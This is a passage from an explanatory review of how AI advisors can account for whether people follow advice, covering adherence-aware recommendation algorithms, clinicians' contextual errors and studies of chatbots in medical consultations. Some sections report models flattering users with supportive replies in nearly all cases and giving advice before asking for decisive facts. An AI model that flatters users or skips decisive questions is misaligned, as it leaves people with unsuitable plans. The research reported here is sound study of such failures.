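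Grand-Clément and Pauphilet recommend that an advisor that knows only a range for θ plan for the lowest value in that range. This cautious approach gives the best result in the worst case. In the car loan example, the advisor would treat everyone as having a 40% chance and recommend the modest plan to all of them, giving up the 2.1 that a truthful answer could add. Planning for the worst case makes more sense when failure is dangerous and the advisor cannot ask the user.

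### Learning how far a person follows advice

Several later algorithms estimate θ from people's behavior. *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos, 2023) uses the share of recommendations that the person has followed so far. If they have followed 7 out of 10, the estimate is 0.70, and if they follow the next one, it rises to 8 out of 11, or 0.73. The algorithm combines this estimate with Q-learning, which learns by trial and error how good each action is in each state.

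Faros and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated shop owner ordering stock and a simulated operator deciding when to repair a machine. When θ was above 0.5, the algorithm did better than both ordinary Q-learning and the person's usual behavior. Below 0.5, it did only slightly better than the usual behavior.

The method requires that the person always do the same thing in the same situation and that the algorithm know what they usually do. Otherwise the algorithm could not tell whether the person was following the advice or their own habits. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out the related problem that when the advice matches the habit, nobody can tell whether the person followed it. For example, if someone has always walked to work, walking again after being advised to does not show that they follow advice.

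A single θ also hides differences between kinds of advice, since the same person may take every tablet and never exercise. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) lets θ vary with the situation and the advice. One of the paper's algorithms starts with an estimate of full adherence, then lowers its estimates as the person rejects suggestions. Starting high ensures that the algorithm tries potentially valuable advice before ruling it out.

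Chen and colleagues also let the algorithm give no advice, in which case the person does what they usually do. They penalize the algorithm by a small amount, β, for each piece of advice, so it gives advice only where this can improve the expected result by at least β. It withholds advice mainly when the person is already doing well or is unlikely to take it. This doesn't settle whether withholding advice for the second reason respects the person.

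They tested this on a version of the video game *Flappy Bird*, in which a player steers a bird past walls and collects stars. One simulated player went after stars, and a more cautious one focused on avoiding walls. With β at 0.3 (a star was worth 1), the algorithm gave little advice to the star collector in the stretch that was nearly all stars, or to the cautious player in the stretch that was nearly all walls.

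These algorithms learn from many attempts. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the number of games in which the algorithm that starts with high estimates gives clearly inferior advice. The limit grows with the squares of the number of steps and the number of states. The algorithms can learn from thousands of crashes by a simulated bird, but a person saves for retirement only once, so an AI advisor would have to start from what is known about similar people and plans, or ask the user.

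The best advice also depends on what people do when they don't follow it, and people who ignore the same recommendation may do very different things. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (Ma, Bastianello and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that learns how well each recommendation turns out on average, using records of what people did after receiving it. The algorithm adds random noise to those records to protect people's privacy.

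Ma and colleagues' test case is a car that recommends one of five accelerations to its driver. If drivers always obeyed, the best recommendation would be to speed up gently. In one simulated group, drivers follow each recommendation only 45% of the time. Those who ignore the advice to speed up gently mostly brake, which has the highest cost of the five actions, while those who ignore the advice to hold their speed mostly accelerate harder, which has a low cost. From their figures, the expected cost is about 1.02 for recommending gentle acceleration and 0.92 for recommending a steady speed. Holding speed is therefore the better recommendation for this group, even though drivers obey both equally often.

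Ma and colleagues also show that an advisor can sometimes skip the learning. If it knows that people depart from advice at most 10% of the time, it can rule out four of the five accelerations before looking at any records. If the limit is 35%, it can rule out only one. The drivers' responses were synthetic, as were the players in the other two studies, so these results don't show that the algorithms would work on real people.

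### When the advice itself changes adherence

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet mostly treat θ as a fixed property of the person. In practice, θ depends on the plan, and they suggest that people may be more likely to follow recommendations close to what they already do. θ may also depend on the explanation, although the short rationales in the pension experiment made no reliable difference.

Adherence also changes with experience. Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, model an app that recommends at most one treatment a day. They represent the patient's current capacity for following advice by a number, x, which changes from day to day:

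x (tomorrow) = a·x (today) + b·(advice given) + c·(advice followed) + noise

The higher x is, the more likely the patient is to follow the next recommendation. The value of b is negative if being asked is a burden. The value of c is positive if following advice builds a habit, and negative if it tires the patient out.

A patient with an even chance of following today's advice has an x, or log-odds of following it, of 0. Suppose being asked lowers x by 0.5 and following the advice raises it by 1. The patient's chance of following tomorrow's advice is then 62% if they follow today's and 38% if they don't. An advisor that considers only today's benefit would pick the most effective exercise. An advisor that plans ahead might pick a shorter walk that the patient will almost certainly take, or ask for nothing that day.

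Pulick and colleagues used synthetic patients, based on data from a trial that encouraged office workers to sit less, to test an algorithm that plans ahead. It did two to three times better than the next best method, measured by how far the worst-served patients fell short of the best possible result. For some types of patient, though, simpler methods that did not plan ahead were good enough. The algorithm also relies on daily check-ins and data on whether the patient followed each recommendation, and a chatbot that someone consults twice a year has neither.

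Withholding advice can also change adherence. *When not to help* (2025) models an AI advisor that is never wrong. A person who follows its advice decides correctly, and a person who ignores it decides as they would have alone. On these assumptions, staying silent can never improve the current decision, so it makes sense only if the person becomes more willing to follow advice later.

How silence affects later engagement seems to depend on the person. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reports that people who considered themselves experts stayed willing to engage with an AI system that advised selectively, while others engaged less with its later advice. An advisor that stays silent because a beginner seems unlikely to listen may therefore make that beginner less likely to listen next time.

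### Diets and debts

Evidence from dieting supports choosing a plan partly for how well people can keep to it. In *Comparison of the Atkins, Ornish, Weight Watchers, and Zone Diets* (2005), Michael Dansinger and colleagues randomly assigned 160 overweight adults to one of the diets for a year. Average weight loss on each diet was between 2.1 and 3.3 kilograms, counting people who dropped out as having lost nothing. Weight loss had almost no correlation with which diet people were on (0.07, where 1 is a perfect correlation), but a fairly strong one with how closely they said they followed it (0.60).

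About half of the people on the two more extreme diets, Atkins and Ornish, dropped out, compared with about a third on the other two, though that difference could be due to chance. The correlation between adherence and weight loss doesn't prove that adherence caused the loss, because people may find it easier to continue a diet once they see it working. But when the diets differ so little on average, an advisor gives up little by recommending the one the person thinks they can stick to.

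Paying off the debt with the highest interest rate first costs least, as long as the person keeps making payments. *Winning the Battle but Losing the War* (Amar, Ariely and colleagues, 2011) found that people playing a debt-management game tended to pay off the smallest debts first, even when larger ones had higher rates. In the game this was a mistake, because it left them with more debt.

Outside the game, closing an account may help people keep paying off their debts. Gal and McShane (2012), in *Can Small Victories Help Win the War?*, studied customers of a debt settlement company. Customers who closed more accounts were more likely to go on to clear all their debts, regardless of how much they had owed on the closed accounts. This may be partly because more determined customers close more accounts. Customers of such companies are in serious financial trouble, so the finding may not apply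 to someone with two credit cards and a steady income.

Putting $1,000 toward a debt at 10% interest instead of one at 20% costs about $100 in extra interest over a year. Suppose becoming debt-free is worth $2,000 to someone, giving up is worth nothing, and they have a 60% chance of finishing if they start with the highest-rate debt. Starting with the smallest debt is then the better advice if it raises that chance to just over 63%. The improvement would have to be greater with a larger debt or a wider gap between the rates.

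### Departures that improve on the advice

Following advice only in part can also help, as it does in one version of Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's five-state example. In this version, the state that gave no reward now gives a reward of 2 per period, and the algorithm's advice no longer leads to the best result. Following the advice half the time returns 0.775, compared with 0.55 for always following it and 0.5 for the usual behavior. This can happen only when the advisor has missed something, so that its advice is not the best for the person's situation.

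Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a study of warehouses run by the retailer Alibaba, where an algorithm recommended a box size for each order. Workers sometimes chose a smaller box because the algorithm didn't account for items that fold or compress. The researchers changed the recommendations for orders where workers were likely to overrule them, which cut departures from the recommendations by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. Unlike the simulations, this is evidence from real workers that advice can improve when it allows for how people respond.

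In another field experiment they cite, merchants at a car-parts retailer overrode a forecasting tool 71% of the time. This reduced profitability by 5.77% on average but raised it for products whose sales were still growing, where the tool probably had too little past data. So even if people are usually wrong to depart from advice, they can be right in cases that someone could identify in advance.

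The savers in Choi and colleagues' pension experiment moved partway toward the recommended portfolio, and they also often made changes that the AI had not suggested. The advice changed how much risk they took, but it did not detectably improve their expected return for a given amount of risk. If an advisor recommended twice the change it wanted because it expected people to go halfway, anyone who followed the advice in full would end up with far more risk than the advisor thought suitable.

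An algorithm that only counts how often people follow its advice cannot distinguish lapses from departures that correct bad advice. If the student with the warehouse job skips four evenings of chemistry a week, the algorithm will record low adherence and perhaps suggest shorter sessions. But the student would still be at work when those sessions started, and needs them scheduled at different hours.

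## Recognizing that a decisive fact is missing

Nothing in the student's request for a revision timetable reveals the warehouse job, so the advisor has to realize that it may be missing a fact it needs. Saul Weiner and Alan Schwartz of the University of Illinois Chicago have measured how often doctors do this. More recent experiments test AI models on much the same task.

### From clue to adjusted plan

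In the four steps Weiner and Schwartz describe, the clinician notices a contextual red flag, asks about it, learns which contextual factor lies behind it, and adjusts the plan to address that factor. *Evaluation of a Patient-Collected Audio Audit and Feedback Quality Improvement Program* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) clinics. A patient's diabetes had worsened, with a standard measure of long-term blood sugar rising from 7.2 to 9.1. The doctor asked why and learned that someone had twice stolen the patient's medicines from the apartment entryway. The doctor had the medicines sent to the clinic's pharmacy instead, and four months later the measure was down to 7.4.

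A contextual error is a plan that doesn't suit the patient because the clinician failed at one of these steps. Another VA patient with worsening diabetes volunteered the decisive fact, that he had given up basketball because of a knee injury. The clinician examined the knee and prescribed a painkiller, but did not connect the loss of exercise with the diabetes or discuss how to exercise without straining the knee. Five months later, the patient's blood sugar was even higher.

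Contextual errors are hard to find in medical records. If a patient cannot afford insulin and the doctor responds to high blood sugar by raising the dose, the decision looks reasonable in the record. A chatbot transcript can mislead in the same way, since it would not show the skipped tablets in the blood-pressure case.

### Actors and hidden recorders

Researchers can get around this by sending an unannounced standardized patient, an actor who poses as a real patient and has a fixed story. The researchers wrote the story, so they know what the doctor missed. *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback* (Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues, 2020) describes how clinicians agree to the visits in advance but don't know when the actors, who carry hidden recorders, will come. After 217 visits, the researchers emailed the clinicians to ask whether they thought they had seen an actor.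 The clinicians suspected an actor in 19 visits, believed the patient was real in 73, and did not reply about the rest.

In *Contextual errors and failures in individualizing patient care*, Weiner, Schwartz and Weaver (2010) had actors play patients in four cases, with and without complications. Doctors produced an error-free plan in 73% of the uncomplicated visits, but in only 22% of those where the patient's circumstances should have changed the plan, and in 9% where there was also a medical complication. The doctors also asked about fewer of the contextual red flags than of the medical ones. In an analysis of 400 visits by actors, cited by Schwartz and colleagues, doctors who overlooked contextual clues ordered more unnecessary tests and treatments, at a median extra cost of $231 a visit.

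In the VA program, real patients recorded 4,496 visits to 666 clinicians. Coders found 6,860 contextual red flags, and the clinicians probed 55% of them. By asking, they learned of 2,164 contextual factors, and patients volunteered another 821, so nearly three quarters of the factors emerged because a clinician asked. But 43% of the probes found no contextual factor. A red flag is therefore a good reason to ask, but an advisor that treated it as proof of such a factor would often be wrong.

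Parents volunteered even less in a small study of trainee pediatricians, *Covert audio recording of the clinical encounter to identify learning needs* (Salehi, Schwartz and Weiner, 2026). The trainees probed 6 of 50 red flags, and parents offered an explanation for only 4 of the other 44. Trainees may well know how to ask, since the paper describes earlier studies in which medical students who knew they were being watched did better than experienced doctors who didn't know they were. A test that tells an AI model to look for missing facts may likewise overestimate how often it looks for them in ordinary use.

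Feedback helped clinicians with some tasks more than others. After feedback from Schwartz and colleagues, the share of clinicians who gave proper guidance on quitting smoking rose from 24% to 58%, but the share who found out why a patient was not taking their diabetes medicine hardly changed, from 59% to 60%. Guidance on smoking follows much the same steps with every patient, which may make it easier to learn than finding out why a particular patient misses doses.

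### Whether adjusted plans improve outcomes

In the VA program, coders checked patients' records four to six months after the visit. The red flag had improved or disappeared after 73% of the adjusted plans, compared with 46% of the others. The odds of improvement were 2.5 times as high with an adjusted plan, after controlling for differences between clinicians and between patients.

This doesn't prove that adjusting the plan caused the improvement, because some problems are easier to solve than others. If a patient's medicines keep getting stolen, a clinic can quickly send them somewhere else, but it can do much less for a parent who has to work whenever the nutrition program meets. Patients with easier problems may be more likely both to get an adjusted plan and to improve.

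Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Electronic Health Record Clinical Decision Support on Contextualization of Care*, tested a software tool in a randomized trial of 452 visits at two Chicago health centers. Before each visit, the patient answered questions about difficulties such as taking medicines or getting to appointments. In 177 visits, chosen at random, the tool showed the clinician these answers along with red flags from the medical record. Clinicians with the tool asked about 59% of red flags, compared with 50% without it. They also adjusted the plan for 58% of contextual factors, compared with 50%, so even with the tool they left about two in five of these factors out of the plan.

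Adjusted plans were again associated with better outcomes (adjusted odds ratio 2.13). But the tool did not improve outcomes. The red flag improved in 42.6% of cases with the tool and 48.5% without it. Once the researchers accounted for whether the clinician had adjusted the plan, the odds of improvement were about the same in both groups (odds ratio 0.96), so the tool had no detectable effect on outcomes beyond its effect on plans.

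The trial assigned the tool at random, but clinicians still decided whose plans to adjust, so the odds ratio of 2.13 is an association, as in the VA program. Comparing the randomized groups could have shown cause and effect, but the tool changed too few plans. Even if adjusting a plan doubles the odds of improvement, an increase of about 8 percentage points in the share of plans adjusted would raise the share of red flags that improve by only about 1.5 points, which a trial of this size could not detect. Its designers had hoped for an increase from 50% to 75%. The trial therefore does not show whether adjusting plans helps patients.

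The VA program provides some further evidence that it does. The hospitalization rate fell from 19.0% to 16.5% among patients whose clinicians received the most intensive feedback. But emergency visits did not fall, and the feedback may have affected other things besides how clinicians adjusted their plans.

### Knowing the medicine without knowing the facts

AI models know a great deal of medicine, but the person consulting them has to supply the relevant facts. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a study of 1,298 UK adults. Each participant read descriptions of a person with a health problem and had to name the likely conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever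 they normally would, mostly search engines or health websites.

Given the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, which accounts for part of the loss. The rest came afterward, because people often did not pick the right condition from the models' suggestions, about two thirds of which were wrong. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information in 16 of them. The user mentioned further symptoms later in just 7 of those 16. One participant withheld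 information on purpose to check the model's answer.

The participants had no real illness to be embarrassed about, and every fact was on the page in front of them. Their incomplete messages suggest that people leave out a lot simply because they don't know what matters. Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with simulated users, who named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. Simulated users and people found different scenarios hard, which is a reason for caution about the experiments below that rely on simulated users.

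The three models date from 2024, and newer ones have replaced them. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a member of the research team reports that studies of newer models suggest the same problems remain. *Hx2Dx* (2026) supports this with models from November 2026. GPT Luna 6 diagnosed 83.9% of cases correctly when given the full case, but 56.3% when given transcripts of interviews by GLM 5.3 Flash, the model that did best when it had to ask for the information. GLM 5.3 Flash had reached 54.4% from its own interviews. Every other model also did better with these transcripts than with its own interviews, but all remained 10 to 28 points below their scores on full cases. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in getting the facts.

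Even a full medical record may lack the facts that decide whether a plan suits someone, and a model may overlook the ones that are there. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) analyzed 178 mistakes by an AI system that reviewed the medicines of patients in England's National Health Service. Only 14% were factual errors, such as misunderstanding a drug. The others were contextual, including 51 cases of acting too confidently and 49 of failing to adapt a standard procedure to the patient.

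Some tests make models look worse than they are. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five models from early 2026 on triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care). The models scored 63.6% on exam-style questions that didn't let them ask for more information, and 70.1% when the messages read like a patient's and the models could answer freely. This 6.5-point improvement is much smaller than the gaps that Bean and colleagues and *Hx2Dx* found.

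### Advice before questions

A user says they are throwing up and may have food poisoning. Over the next few messages they add that they are thirsty and tired, have a "sugar problem," and skipped their injection because they were not eating. Their breathing is strange, their stomach hurts, and they plan to go to sleep. This could be diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes that missed insulin can cause. The user skipped the insulin deliberately because it seemed sensible, and did not think to mention it at first.

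Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) wrote this case and three others for *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, to study what they call the preformulation gap, the distance between a patient's vague first complaint and a problem a clinician can work with. In July 2026 they sent the messages to three models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 9 of the 12 first replies, the models gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any question. In the vomiting case, all three recommended home care and listed danger signs, but none asked about long-term illnesses or regular medicines.

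Advice in a first reply is sometimes fine. Telling someone who is vomiting to sip water does little harm, and 8 of the 12 replies also asked at least three useful questions. But a sick person might read the first few lines, decide it's only food poisoning, and close the chat. The models were more careful when the opening message sounded alarming. When a patient wrote "chest hurt", all three gave emergency warnings and asked questions.

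The researchers then instructed the models to ask, before giving advice, the few questions most likely to change how urgent the case seemed. First replies that began with self-care advice fell from 9 to 0. But only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about major medical conditions, and none specifically asked about diabetes or insulin.

In these conversations the patient's messages followed a script, so the patient revealed the diabetes whether or not the model asked. Hua and colleagues therefore repeated two of the cases with a simulated patient who gave medical facts only in answer to questions. The patient still mentioned the skipped insulin at some point regardless of the questions, but revealed the diabetes before then in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of the three with it. In the other case, about a possible blood clot in the leg, the patient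 revealed in all six conversations the long car ride that made a clot more likely.

These results show that a model can ask questions first and still ask the wrong ones. They don't show that the instruction made the models worse, because one out of three against none out of three is too small a difference with so few conversations. The instruction tells the model to ask about age, location, severity, timing and danger signs, but not about existing illnesses or medicines. Adding those would probably help this patient, though no checklist can include every fact that might be decisive. All the models recognized the danger once told about the insulin.

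A larger test, *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), found the same tendency to give advice too soon. It evaluated 11 models at 269 points in medical conversations. When the right step was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of replies did so, even with a prompt that improved most models' overall scores.

Asking more questions does not always help, however. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) sorted the failures of GPT-4o and other models in simulated consultations. In 30% of the failures, the model never asked the few questions human reviewers considered decisive. In 40%, it had enough information but still did not commit to a diagnosis. A question is worth asking only if the answer could change the advice, as in the car loan example.

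Models also assume that people have completed earlier steps. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested seven models on guiding patients through wound care at home. The models sometimes confirmed things they could not see ("Yes, that is tape") or told the patient to move on without checking whether they had finished the current step. Giving the models the written procedure showed them the next step, but not what the patient had done. This is a small-scale version of ignoring the user's behavior, and it could happen as easily with a debt plan whose second step assumes that the user has already called the bank.

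### Telling a model what it does not know

A model that fails to ask for a decisive fact may not have noticed it was missing, or may have noticed and carried on. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) examined this in teams of AI agents, where a model might, for example, never seek critical information that a teammate held. When models failed at sharing information, emotional intelligence or taking initiative, they had recognized the problem beforehand in only 12% to 20% of cases. Users differ from teammates, but if models fail with users for the same reason, they need help noticing that something is missing.

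Litvak and Liu (2026), in *The Severance Problem*, tried to provide this help by adding a list to the model's instructions. They named the problem after a television series in which people at work remember nothing of their lives outside. The list covers six areas of the user's life: body, timeline, stakes, history, roles and inner life. Each is marked "unknown" until the model has information about it.

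Litvak and Liu invented 10 people and 30 requests for advice, such as how to start training for a marathon or whether to ignore an eviction notice. For each request, they listed the facts about a person that could make the usual advice unsafe. Five models answered the requests with and without this list, and with and without memory, a short summary of the person. GPT-5.2 graded the replies. The table shows the averages across the five models.

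| What the model had | Missing facts named per reply | Replies with invented personal details | Harmful replies | Usefulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.0 | 0.3% | 14.3% | 3.2 |
| List of unknowns | 4.5 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 3.1 |
| Memory | 1.6 | 6.5% | 9.1% | 3.6 |
| Memory and list | 3.3 | 2.7% | 5.4% | 3.4 |

The list roughly doubled the number of missing facts that the models named, while memory alone lowered that number for every model. Some of that drop is expected, because a model that has a person's age in memory doesn't need to ask for it. But memory also led models to invent details, and sometimes they failed to use what they had. In one case, the model's memory included that Amara, a fictional person, sometimes felt tightness in her chest. When she asked about marathon training, the model enthusiastically recommended it as a way to relieve stress and never mentioned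 the symptom. When the model also had the list, it raised the symptom first.

The list made replies slightly less useful, by about 0.1 points without memory and 0.2 with it, because the models asked questions where they would otherwise have answered. In a follow-up test with one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4, usefulness rose once the model had answers to its questions, going from 3.24 to 3.51 with the list and no memory. However, those answers came straight from the invented person's profile, so they were always true and complete, and real users would not always be so forthcoming.

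It is less clear why the list works. The prompt with the list also includes an instruction to name what is unknown and ask whether it matters, which the prompt without the list lacks. When Litvak and Liu replaced the six areas with labels such as "slot 1," Claude Sonnet 4 named 5.64 missing facts per reply, compared with 5.84 for the full list and 2.56 for no list. The particular areas seem to matter less than a reminder that something is unknown. The full list produced fewer harmful replies than the neutral labels, but the counts were small, roughly one against five in 300 replies.

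Almost all of the grades come from AI judges. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed on the order of the main results, though it was stricter about harmful advice and invented details. Two people compared 50 pairs of replies on each of two measures, the number of unknowns mentioned and how well the reply fit the person, and agreed with the AI judge 97% of the time. The human check did not cover harm or usefulness. The grading instructions also give higher marks for fit and usefulness to replies that address the facts the researchers had listed, which favors a prompt that tells the model to ask about unknowns.

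### Whether people notice the questions

A model's questions help only if people answer them. Sayres and colleagues built a version of Google's Gemini that asks about a person's situation, and refined it over three rounds of interviews. In the first round, 8 of 10 people preferred a chatbot that asked questions for several turns over one that answered immediately. One said it felt more like talking to a doctor.

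In the second round, the chatbot gave long answers with questions in the middle or at the end. Only one person in ten answered them directly. Others did not notice them or took them as rhetorical "questions for me to ask myself." A transcript of such a conversation would show that the chatbot asked the right question, even though the user never supplied the missing fact.

For the final study, the researchers put the chatbot's questions in the main column of the screen and its answer so far in a column beside it. They had 130 people discuss their own health questions with this chatbot and with ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, which asked no questions in 90% of its first replies. People rated the questioning chatbot as more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but they did not prefer it for future questions or find it easier to use. Only the questioning chatbot had the new layout, which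 may explain some of the difference in ratings. The study measured what people thought of the conversations, so it cannot show whether the questions led to better advice.

### When the missing fact is the user's own part

The fact that would change the advice may be the user's own behavior, such as skipping blood-pressure tablets. An advisor that accepts the user's account will look for the cause of the problem elsewhere.

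*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) compares human and AI replies to 1,280 situations posted on Reddit. An AI judge classed 46.2% of the human replies as supportive, meaning they comforted the person while respecting their judgment and staying realistic. For GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the share was between 91.3% and 99.8%. People gave challenging or purely practical replies much more often than the models did.

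A supportive reply in this sense is not flattery, and the human replies were not always good advice. But a model that supports nearly everyone will rarely challenge people who need to be challenged. When Kumar and colleagues let a smaller model, Olmo-3-7B, try each situation six times, it gave at least one suitable reply in 97.2% of the cases that called for support but in 7.9% of those that called for a challenge.

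Making models more critical is a poor remedy. Versions of Olmo that Kumar and colleagues trained to copy the human replies challenged people more. But where the human reply had been a constructive challenge, 57% to 68% of these models' replies were harsh and offered no way forward. The models also challenged people in more than a tenth of the situations where an AI judge rated a challenge as unwarranted. An advisor trained this way could easily go from ignoring a user's behavior to assuming the worst about it.

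Models sometimes identify the problem but mention it too briefly to help. In *MedRedFlag* (2026), physicians reviewed 10 replies in which GPT-5 had corrected a false assumption in a patient's question. In three of them, the correction took up no more than 5% of the reply, and the rest answered the question. For instance, if a patient asks how to tell whether a dangerous diet is working, a model may warn against the diet and then explain what to monitor. The physicians also found that when a patient assumed a particular diagnosis, models tended to discuss it without first asking about other symptoms.

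Researchers often measure an AI's agreement with a user by checking whether its reply finds fault with them. The AI judge in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) looks for any blame, even partial or implied. This makes sense for quarrels between people but less so for health or money plans, because an advisor can ask about skipped tablets without blaming anyone. A judge that counted only blame would miss that the advisor had raised the user's part in the problem.

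## Asking so that people can answer truthfully

When an advisor asks the user with high blood pressure whether they skip tablets, the answer may be untrue because the user is embarrassed or doesn't remember. The advisor can word the question to make it easier to answer truthfully, and must then decide how far to rely on the answer.

### Why people shade their answers

*The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) reviews how people misreport sensitive facts in surveys and gives three motives. People may fear material consequences, such as a fine or the loss of a benefit, worry about being judged, or want to protect their self-image even when nobody else will see the answer. A person in debt who is asked about gambling could have all three motives. They may fear that the lender will find out, expect a lecture, and dislike thinking of themselves as a gambler.

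These motives mostly lead people to deny embarrassing behavior. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a study of Ugandan businesses in which 85% of those that had evaded tax denied it. People seldom confess to embarrassing things they haven't done, which helps explain why admissions of missed doses are more reliable than denials.

But many wrong answers are honest. Wagner and Miller (2004), in *Is the Influence of Social Desirability on Patients' Self-Reported Adherence Overrated?*, followed 30 people taking HIV drugs from bottles with electronic caps. The patients reported taking 83% of their doses over the previous three days, but the caps recorded 65%. When the researchers showed them the records, 8 of the 14 who had overstated their adherence said they must have forgotten. The other 6 insisted they had taken the tablets and suspected a faulty cap, though the caps worked when staff tested them.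 Taking a tablet is so routine that people easily confuse one day's dose with another's.

Only 20% of these patients said they had ever falsely told a clinician that they had missed no doses. In *Perspectives of US women participating in a candidate PrEP study*, a paper on HIV-prevention drugs, 21% of 130 women said they had at least sometimes deliberately overstated their adherence to staff. Deliberate concealment is therefore common enough to matter, but an advisor that treats every wrong answer as a lie will often be mistaken.

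People also answer wrongly because they misunderstand the plan or don't see the point of the question. *Have You Been Taking Your Pills?* (Steele, Jackson and Gutmann, 1990) describes a patient who took a blood-pressure drug twice a day instead of the prescribed three times. This patient could honestly have said yes when asked about taking the medicine as prescribed. The student with the warehouse job might answer "most evenings" when asked about free time, not realizing that the advisor will build a timetable around that answer.

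### Asking for details

Steele and colleagues studied recordings of 75 clinic visits by patients with high blood pressure. Just before the visit, 38 of the patients had told a researcher that they had missed at least eight doses in the past month. The clinicians didn't know this, and how often they found out varied with how they asked.

In nine of these 38 visits, the clinician asked only indirectly, for example about changes the patient had noticed since starting the drug, and never discovered the problem. A simple yes-or-no question revealed it in 8 of 13 visits, and detailed questions about which drugs the patient took, how much and when revealed it in 8 of 10. The numbers are small and the clinicians chose their own approach, so this is weak evidence that the detailed questions caused the difference. But the transcripts clearly show how the simpler questions failed.

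One clinician praised the patient's blood pressure reading and then asked, "You've been taking your medications?" After that praise, it would have been awkward to say no. Another clinician asked in a single sentence whether the patient had run out of any tablets or missed any. This patient, who had told the researcher about frequently missing doses, answered only about running out, and the clinician moved on. An AI advisor can make the same mistakes if it congratulates a saver on their progress before asking about missed transfers, or asks three things at once. It should ask one question at a time and put it where the user will see it, since the people in Sayres and colleagues' study overlooked questions in the middle of long answers.

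Asking "how many" instead of "whether" treats some missed doses as expected and lets the person answer more precisely. In a study of 70 people with HIV, described in aidsmap's *Which are the most useful questions to measure adherence?*, the best of six questions was how many doses they had missed in the last fortnight. But counts can still be inaccurate. *Optimal recall period and response task for self-reported HIV medication adherence* (2007) compared three kinds of question about the past month with electronic records from 156 people. Answers given as a frequency or a percentage overstated adherence by 12 percentage points on average, compared with 3 for ratings of how well people had done. People may find it easier to judge that they did "fairly well" than to count events they don't remember. Since a rating doesn't show which doses they missed, an advisor might ask for a rating first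 and then ask about particular days.

### Choosing the period

Adherence experts often recommend asking about a short, recent period. According to *Language-concordant automated telephone queries to assess medication adherence in a diverse population*, this is because people find it easier to admit lapses over a few days and have less to remember. In interviews for *Cognitive and Field Testing of a New Set of Medication Adherence Self-Report Items*, people disagreed about what "the last week" covered, and "the last 7 days" worked better.

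The evidence for asking about short periods is weaker than the advice suggests. In the 2007 comparison, people overstated their adherence by 17 points when asked about three days, 14 points for seven days and 9 points for a month. *Evaluation of self-report adherence measures and their associations with detectable viral load* mentions one explanation, that patients take their medicine more reliably just before an appointment, so the last few days are better than usual. A single forgotten dose also distorts the result more over three days than over thirty.

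Answers are even less accurate when the question covers a very long period. Tamene, Lakew and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the validity of self-reported adherence measures for multiple micronutrient supplementation*, visited 1,243 pregnant women in Ethiopia who were meant to take a daily supplement. A count of the remaining tablets showed that 49% had taken at least 65% of their doses. When the women reported how many days they had missed since they started, 82% appeared to have taken that many. Answers to the 30-day question classified the most women correctly, but still misclassified 37%.

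The best period to ask about also depends on which mistake would do more harm. *Measuring Tuberculosis Medication Adherence* checked the answers of patients in India against urine tests. Asking about the last four days caught more of the nonadherent patients than asking about their last missed dose, but it also wrongly flagged more of the others. In most conversations, an advisor could ask about the last seven days and then ask whether that was a typical week. The second question matters most when the user's schedule is irregular. A student who works rotating shifts may have studied every evening last week and be unable to study at all next week.

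### Whether forgiving wording works

Forgiving wording presents lapses as common, or offers people an answer that sounds less like a confession. Daoust, Nadeau and colleagues tested such wording on Canadians during the first months of the pandemic (*How to Survey Citizens’ Compliance with COVID-19 Public Health Measures*, 2020). Half of each sample first read that some people had changed their behavior while others had carried on as before, and that some wanted to change but could not. Everyone then reported whether they had done things such as having visitors in the last week.

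With this introduction alone, admissions rose by only 2 to 3 percentage points. In a separate sample, the researchers kept the introduction and added "only when it was necessary/occasionally" to the possible answers of yes, no and unsure. Admissions then rose by 8 to 11 points, roughly doubling. *A guilt-free strategy increases self-reported non-compliance with COVID-19 preventive measures* (Daoust, Bélanger and colleagues, 2021) tested a similar combination in 12 countries and found average increases of 9 to 16 points, depending on the behavior.

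Neither study could check what people had actually done, so the additional admissions may not all have been true. Someone who said no because a visit seemed too minor to count might choose "only when necessary" if offered that answer. To test this, Daoust and colleagues used the same wording in Canada for activities that the government had not banned, such as shopping for inessential goods. Admissions rose by about 3 points for these activities and about 10 for those that broke the rules. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from easing embarrassment, though some may come from the additional answers.

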